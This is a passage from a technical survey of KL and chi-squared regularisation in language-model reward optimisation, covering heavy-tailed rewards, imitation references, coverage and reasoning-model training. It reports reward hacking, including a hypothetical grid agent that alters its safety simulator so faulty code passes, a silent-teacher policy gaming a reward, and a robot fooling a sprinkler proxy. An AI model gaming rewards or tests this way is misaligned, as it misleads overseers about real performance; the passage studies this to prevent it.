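An example in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) translates into a simple policy that usually answers as the reference does, but with probability $1/\log n$ returns the best of $n$ responses. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of at most about $\log n$ nats from the reference, so the mixture is never more than 1 nat away. Suppose scores exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$, which is a much thinner tail than $1/t^2$ but still a heavy one. The average score then rises by about 8 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 15 for $n$ = 1 million, and the gain keeps growing without limit as $n$ increases. With normal scores, the gain would shrink towards zero, because the best of $n$ improves only as $\sqrt{\log n}$.

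Zhang, Li and colleagues also proved that ordinary best-of-n cannot inflate the proxy this way for tails of this type, since its average proxy score grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound applies only to the proxy score, so the true score may still not improve. Kwa and colleagues studied a similar method that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true score and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the true score's, the average true score returns to the reference policy's as the threshold rises, because a very high proxy score nearly always comes from an extreme error rather than an excellent response.

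The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the budget, but training may not find them. Policies learn from responses they have sampled. A response that the reference policy gives once in 100 million samples has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in 2 million samples from it, the number of responses in a run like those of Ziegler and colleagues. Training can still reach extreme responses gradually if moderately overrated ones lead towards them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, both the reward and the divergence will probably grow, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about caps on KL divergence and controllers that hold it at a target. Once the divergence cannot grow, a policy can still raise its proxy score by making its rare hacks more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere.

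### Light tails and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors. Suppose the proxy is the true score $V$ plus an error $X$, where $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit. The average true score of the optimal policy then grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls towards zero.

The exponential form of the optimal policy explains why. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that splits in two:

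$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because the error is independent of the true score, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$. The policy gets the same average true score as one that optimised $V$ directly with the same $\beta$, although it moves further from the reference. This result requires tails thin enough for these factors to have a finite average at every $\beta$, as they do when scores are normally distributed.

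To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text that a language model writes.

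A sample of 16,000 texts contains little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also ran an automated search for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and the Llama model gave it a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Returning this string 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. In the heavy-tailed case, by contrast, extreme scores are common enough that a model can raise its average score greatly with only a small KL divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so higher-scoring strings may exist.

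Later work has not found heavy tails in ordinary reward models either. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that common open models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, and they had to alter the rewards to study heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail for each prompt and argues that the tail should determine how strongly to optimise. However, it defines a heavy tail as many responses scoring near the maximum, and its scores lie between 0 and 1, so it does not concern unlimited errors.

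Gao and colleagues had clearly measured over-optimisation, which should not happen if reward models are light-tailed and their errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. A reward model that overrates length, for example, makes its largest errors on answers that are too long to be good, so selecting for those errors lowers quality. They also considered that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

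Selecting for higher proxy scores can stop improving the true score even when the errors average zero at every level of quality and every distribution is light-tailed. Suppose the true score has a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true score between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. Nearly all responses above a very high proxy threshold will then have true scores between −1 and 1, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large true score. Their average true score therefore cannot keep growing as the threshold rises.

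Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error if the true goal is also heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one. A cap also does not prevent the behaviours in the first table, which can arise even when the reward is modest and their probability under the reference is small.

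### A reference policy that imitates trusted people

Developers often choose a reference policy because it imitates people who would not do certain harmful things. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to the reference policy does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Training an imitator makes the divergence of the people's behaviour from the imitator's small. A KL penalty makes the policy's divergence from the imitator small. With ordinary distances, these two facts would limit how far the policy could be from the people. KL divergence has no such rule, known as the triangle inequality. Suppose trusted people never delete a user's files, but the imitator does so once in a million times:

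- The people's divergence from the imitator is about one millionth of a nat, so the imitation looks almost perfect.
- A policy that deletes files 9.5 per cent of the time is 1 nat from the imitator.
- The same policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because they never do this at all.

An imitator has good reason to leave some probability on such acts, because its finite data may not show what the person would refuse to do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues proved that this can allow almost any reward-seeking behaviour when the imitator is an ideal one based on Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is a form of Bayesian prediction that here considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts. A hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to write as a program gets a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses get more weight.

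For any event that has never happened before, each hypothesis about the person has a variant in which the person behaves identically until the event and then acts to maximise the policy's reward. The variant's program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, a target just below the highest achievable value, and a procedure for finding a plan that beats the target. Until the event happens, each hypothesis and its variant make the same predictions, so their relative weights do not change. The variants together therefore keep at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and a policy that starts maximising reward after the event has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta \log 2$ nats from the imitator over its whole lifetime.

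More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The size of $\Delta$ matters for real systems. If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far above the 10 or 20 nats that developers might allow for one response. The bound is more worrying for an agent whose KL budget covers months of actions. The bound also concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is the main limitation of their negative result.

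### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction training. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the policy's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the researchers designed the policy network so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the conversation. They had first tried a constant penalty per token, but it was either too weak to stop a high-scoring strategy or too strong for the policy to learn anything.

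The trained teacher often said nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a conversation of short, empty turns collected many rewards. At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the policy could stay silent turn after turn, and it also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. At 10 nats, it was less consistent. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the reference policy also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence.

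GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Empty turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20, even though the longer conversations had lower divergence per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total divergence rather than divergence per token.

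This failure did not require a heavy-tailed reward, since no reply could earn more than 1. It is less clear whether imperfect imitation caused it. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if its probability under the reference is 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain such persistent silence, which would mean that Mixtral overestimated its probability, but they did not check the training data. They trained three policies with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward. The experiment also does not test the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence is simple for other reasons.

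### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy, which two of them had helped develop earlier. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, instead of averaging over them. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the policy asks a person for help.

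Suppose two hypotheses remain, with equal weight, and the first is correct:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | – |
| Cautious imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

The person would never take action C. A budget of 1 nat would let a policy take it 56 per cent of the time if the reference were the ordinary imitator, but no finite budget would allow it if the reference were the cautious imitator. In general, if the set contains the correct hypothesis, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy therefore diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the cautious imitator, so a budget on its divergence from the imitator limits both. This method applies the minimum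 rule for reward-model ensembles to the reference policy.

If the threshold for staying in the set is low enough, the set contains the correct hypothesis throughout with high probability. A low threshold keeps more hypotheses and so leads to more requests for help, but the probability of asking tends to zero over time.

Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator. Several imitation models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Reward-model ensembles give some reason to doubt such coverage, because models that share training data also share mistakes. Even a perfect imitator would keep the policy close to what people do, which limits how far the policy could surpass them.

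### How much information a safe objective needs

Kwa and Cohen both consider policies with a limited divergence from the reference. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent that has no such limit and maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A large blackout then becomes much more likely.

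They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over. This is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the value that results when a capable agent optimises an arbitrary reward, which they assume is close to zero on a scale where the first is much higher. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. If the agent is to stay above the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least

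$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(b)\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $\text{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and $b$ is the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, one can calculate how likely a capable agent is to achieve it, averaged over the environments it might face, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest of these probabilities. It matters because a designer who specifies one safe outcome has achieved little if the agent probably can't reach it. The reward must also identify safe alternatives.

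With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If no outcome is achievable in more than one environment in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A preference label supplies at most 1 bit, so a proxy learned from labels alone would need billions of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could reach billions of terabytes, because they assume that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

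The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise between outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the requirement would remain huge if each group were as hard to reach as its individual members. That condition seems doubtful for broad groups, because a capable agent could keep the grid running in some way in almost any environment. This would bring $p_{\max}$ close to 1 and remove most of the requirement.

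Marklund and colleagues then show that limiting the agent can make even a poorly informed proxy useful. The agent maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward minus its KL divergence from a reference that chooses evenly among the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are sometimes better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the reference. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much optimisation leads to catastrophe, but an agent that doesn't optimise at all achieves nothing.

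This agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but it does not identify the right $\lambda$ or guarantee that a particular proxy will help. It also starts from a harmless reference, whereas Cohen and colleagues worry that the reference may contain harmful behaviour that a policy could amplify. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn preferences while the agent operates, so that designers can correct the reward when they see its effects. Their theorem assumes a reward fixed in advance, so it does not cover this case.

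## Replacing KL with stricter measures of distance (2024 onwards)

To charge more than KL divergence does for making a rare response common, two groups of researchers proposed chi-squared divergence in 2024. It depends on the probability ratio itself instead of the ratio's logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\big(\pi(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

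Suppose training makes one response more likely and scales all the others down in proportion.

| Change in the response's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 60% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| From 1 in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |

The second change is 5.5 times as large as the first when measured by KL, but about 23,000 times as large when measured by chi-squared. Under a chi-squared limit of 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million response can rise to only 0.1 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent under a KL limit of 1 nat. The chi-squared limit keeps a behaviour below 1 per cent if the reference gives it a probability below about 1 in 10,000, whereas the KL limit requires a probability below about $10^{-46}$.

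The penalty also changes the shape of the optimal policy. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor grows in proportion to the score, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The earlier example had a dull answer (70 per cent under the reference, score 0), a good one (29.9 per cent, score 1) and a faulty one (0.1 per cent, score 6 but worth −1). The two penalties treat it very differently:

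| $\beta$ | Faulty answer, KL | Average true score, KL | Faulty answer, chi-squared | Average true score, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 21.1% | 0.21 | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | −0.97 | 1.2% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 100% | −1.00 | 2.0% | 0.96 |

The same $\beta$ does not give the two penalties the same strength, but their best results can be compared. With KL, the true score never rises above 0.40 at any $\beta$, while with chi-squared it reaches 0.96. Chi-squared still fails when the penalty is too weak. At $\beta = 0.005$, the policy gives only the faulty answer.

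### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used chi-squared divergence to work out when a higher proxy reward guarantees a higher true reward. They define a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This excludes rewards that never tracked the goal, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows the two rewards to differ by any amount where the reference policy rarely goes. They say a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A policy whose true reward peaks and then loses half its gain over the reference has therefore over-optimised without reward hacking.

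Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's improvements over the reference, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof starts by scaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, then subtracting $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to the new policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The error can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy's improvement, and the rest must be $\rho$ times the improvement in the true reward.

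With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the error can account for up to 0.6 standard deviations of the rise in proxy reward. If a policy's proxy reward has risen by 0.9, its true reward has risen by at least 0.375, but if its proxy reward has risen by only 0.5, its true reward may have fallen. To use the bound, a developer has to know the correlation, which requires some measurements of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. In those cases, the bound can prevent hacking only by keeping the policy at the reference.

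### Comparing the states that policies visit

The chi-squared divergence in this bound compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the two policies' action probabilities in each state.

The difference matters when small changes accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy administers insulin and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so that every dose looks ordinary but the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects the unusual glucose levels.

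Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost every penalty based only on action choices fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently into a state that the proxy overrates. If that chance is small enough, doubling it hardly changes the policy's action choices, but the policy then spends about a third more of its time in the bad state.

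The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because the prompts come from a fixed set that the policy cannot influence. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Kwa and colleagues objected that KL divergence has the same weakness when developers apply it to visited states. They are right, because their theorem about heavy-tailed rewards holds for any distribution. Chi-squared divergence avoids this weakness if the proxy has a finite variance $\sigma^2$ under the reference, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the rise in the average proxy reward to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. For example, scores that exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt t}$ are heavy-tailed but have a standard deviation of about 4.5. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 can raise their average by at most 0.45, while a KL divergence of 0.01 nats sets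 no limit.

The protection disappears if the scores have infinite variance. For example, if scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-1.5}$, a policy that favours scores above $10^{12}$ can raise the average by about 300 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01. Laidlaw's guarantee also doesn't apply, because it relies on a correlation, which requires finite variances.

### Results in five environments

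Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where optimising the proxy without a penalty leads to hacking:

- **Traffic:** the policy drives some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is a short commute. The hacking policy stops a car on the slip road for ever, so the motorway traffic never has to slow down.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
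- **Glucose:** this is the insulin task described above.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear to be watered.
- **Chatbot:** a 1.4-billion-parameter policy trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score.

To penalise visited states, they trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between how often the two policies visit a state, and they subtracted a term based on this estimate from the reward. For chi-squared divergence, the term grows exponentially with the output, and training crashed unless they capped it. The cap also limits the penalty for the most extreme ratios, which chi-squared divergence is supposed to penalise most.

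The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best coefficient for each penalty. For the penalty on visits, it shows the better of two versions, one comparing states alone and the other comparing state-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
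| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.62 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

The KL figure of 7.62 for tomatoes comes from the paper's full results, since its summary table uses a worse coefficient and gives 7.07.

Penalising visits instead of actions made more difference than replacing KL with chi-squared. With either divergence, penalties on actions did no better than the reference policy on glucose, while penalties on visits recovered most of the possible gain. Chi-squared was clearly better than KL only on tomatoes, and KL did slightly better on the pandemic task, though by less than the variation between runs. All these results depend on choosing the coefficient using the true reward, which a developer would not have.

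Chi-squared looks more useful when the right coefficient is uncertain. In the chatbot test, it beat the reference at every coefficient tried from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at KL's best coefficient, one of the five runs ended in reward hacking, with a 12 per cent win rate against the reference as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The five chi-squared runs all had win rates between 52 and 54 per cent.

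However, the KL penalty in the chatbot test penalised the opposite divergence from the standard one, because Laidlaw and colleagues put the K3 estimate in the loss. The gradient of their chi-squared loss contains the same opposite-divergence term plus half the true chi-squared gradient. A correctly implemented KL penalty might have done better, so this test is weak evidence that chi-squared has an advantage over the KL penalty that developers intend to use.

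### Coverage and chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at the same divergence by asking which policies a set of comparisons can evaluate. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data, and measure how well the data cover a policy by

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

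A low value means good coverage. If a policy always gives the same answer and the reference gives that answer half the time, the coefficient is 2. If the reference gives it once in a thousand times, the coefficient is 1,000. The reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most roughly $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ times its typical error on the data, so in the second case it could be about 32 times as large. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism, because it penalises a policy according to how wrong its estimated reward might be.

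Their method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The $z$ term comes from the chi-squared penalty and the $\log z$ term from a KL penalty. They kept the KL penalty because chi-squared alone can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, as it does with the dull answer at $\beta = 0.3$, and the formula that expresses the reward through the policy then no longer holds. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability by at most roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with roughly $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

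With $n$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the resulting policy's true reward is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$ below that of any other policy $\pi'$. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as the best policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee instead depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if a good, well-covered policy exists.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. A safe answer has a probability of one-half under the reference policy and a reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each. One of them has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, as do all remaining answers. The $n$ comparisons may well include neither rare answer, so the reward model can mistake the worthless one for the best. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives that worthless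 answer 96 per cent of the time under a KL penalty and 0.6 per cent of the time under a chi-squared penalty. With a better choice of $\beta$, near 0.14, the policy under a KL penalty would still give the safe answer 94 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues needed a more elaborate example to show that DPO can fail at every $\beta$.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Its constant grows as $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities that nobody can measure from the data, and a default choice replaces $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}$ with $C^{\pi'}$ in the bound. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

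They tested $\chi$PO on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
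| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, in the first row, the methods performed about equally well. $\chi$PO deteriorated much less with long training or a weak penalty, although it still lost 8 points by the fourth pass at $\beta = 0.05$. It also stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same $\beta$, so part of its advantage may come from moving less far from the reference.

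### Best-of-n under the stricter measure

Best-of-n looks much less cautious when measured by chi-squared. It multiplies the probability density of a response at rank $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$C = \int_0^1 \big(nu^{n-1}\big)^2\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

For large $n$ this is about $n/2$, so the KL divergence of 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 30,000.

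Laidlaw's bound can then help us choose how many samples to draw. The last column below gives the improvement in true reward that the bound guarantees if the proxy's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward.

| n | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Guaranteed improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.71 |
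| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | None |

The bound describes a worst case. If the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal, the true reward keeps improving however large $n$ is. A developer who follows the bound gives up that gain to protect against proxies that fail at high scores.

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty to the samples themselves. The developer draws many responses, gives each a weight of $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$, sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1, and returns one response at random with probability proportional to its weight. As the number of samples grows, this approaches the chi-squared optimum for that $\beta$. In the example with three answers, it would return the faulty one about 2 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.3$, even with millions of samples. Ordinary best-of-n returns the faulty answer 63 per cent of the time with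 1,000 samples, but with 15 samples best-of-n has an average true score of 0.97, as good as the chi-squared optimum. Weighted sampling does not improve on best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$, but extra samples do not make its results worse.

### The cost of a stricter distance

A chi-squared penalty discourages rare improvements as well as rare errors, as a KL penalty does, but more strongly. This is a serious drawback, because training often aims to make a rare behaviour routine. If a model checks its work in one answer out of 10,000, training it to check every answer produces a KL divergence of 9.2 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. BSPO, which rules out unsupported tokens altogether, can allow such a change if the reward model's data contain enough examples of the behaviour.

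Long answers make the problem worse. Suppose that at each of 300 tokens the reference model gives two synonyms equal probability, while the policy gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The KL divergence from this harmless change of style is 6 nats, but the chi-squared divergence reaches about 129,000 because the probability ratios multiply across tokens. The chi-squared divergence is also difficult to estimate from samples, because it depends heavily on a few responses with very large ratios.

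The language-model experiments in both papers used small policies, with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters. Reward models or other language models judged the outputs, and Huang and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. At that size, chi-squared penalties made results less sensitive to the choice of coefficient but did not raise peak performance much. The experiments do not show whether this holds for large models that write long answers, where the penalty would be both harsher and more difficult to estimate.

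## Moving or removing the reference policy in training on verifiable rewards (2025 onwards)

In 2025, many developers training models to reason weakened the KL penalty, repeatedly reset its reference policy or dropped the penalty altogether. The main purpose of a KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but for many problems in mathematics and programming, developers could now replace the reward model with verifiable rewards. A program that checks answers has no training data for the policy to stray from, so it seemed much harder to exploit.

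Learning to reason at length also changes a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without worked examples from people. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for marking its reasoning off from its answer. Over the 10,400 training steps, the model's responses grew much longer, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

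### Reasons for dropping or keeping the penalty

DeepSeek did use a KL penalty for R1-Zero, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. A penalty this small could slow the policy's movement away from the reference, but it put almost no limit on where the policy could end up. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy under this penalty would answer correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time, even if the reference did so once in a billion attempts. This holds for either direction of the divergence.

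*DAPO* (2025), the variant of GRPO that loosened the upper clipping limit, has no KL penalty. Its developers, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argued that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. This argument is incomplete, because a policy may need to move far in some directions but be damaged by moving in others. Five other changes together raised the model's AIME accuracy from 30 to 50 per cent. The developers measured the effect of adding each one, but their comparison does not include removing the KL penalty.

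*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, followed DAPO in omitting the KL penalty. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, and Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, also left it out, partly to avoid running a second model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

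DeepSeek later adjusted the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. It also corrects the gradient error that Tang and Munos found in GRPO by multiplying the K3 estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that wrote the response. Because this ratio depends on the weights being trained, differentiating the product supplies the missing part of the gradient. In the earlier example with two answers, that part is −0.003, which corrects the gradient from 0.100 to 0.097.

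A KL penalty can also act as a trust region, limiting how far each update moves the policy. In the controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which trained models from scratch, GRPO collapsed without a KL penalty when reward was rare and came only at the end of a response. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the batch, so the result is evidence for limiting each step but doesn't show that reasoning models need a fixed reference.

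Moving far from the starting model made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Ziegler and colleagues had relied on the reference policy to keep text coherent while the reward covered only style. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek instead added the share of words in the target language to the reward. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning more readable.

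### Resetting the reference

DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty covered only the distance moved since the last replacement. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, gives a reason for this. The researchers kept a KL penalty because it preserved variety, stabilised learning and reduced overfitting to spurious rewards, but as the policy moved away from its reference, the penalty began to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. They therefore periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, uses the same technique.

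In theory, resets give up the limit on total distance. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the second applies the same factor to the result:

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \dots, \qquad \pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}.$$

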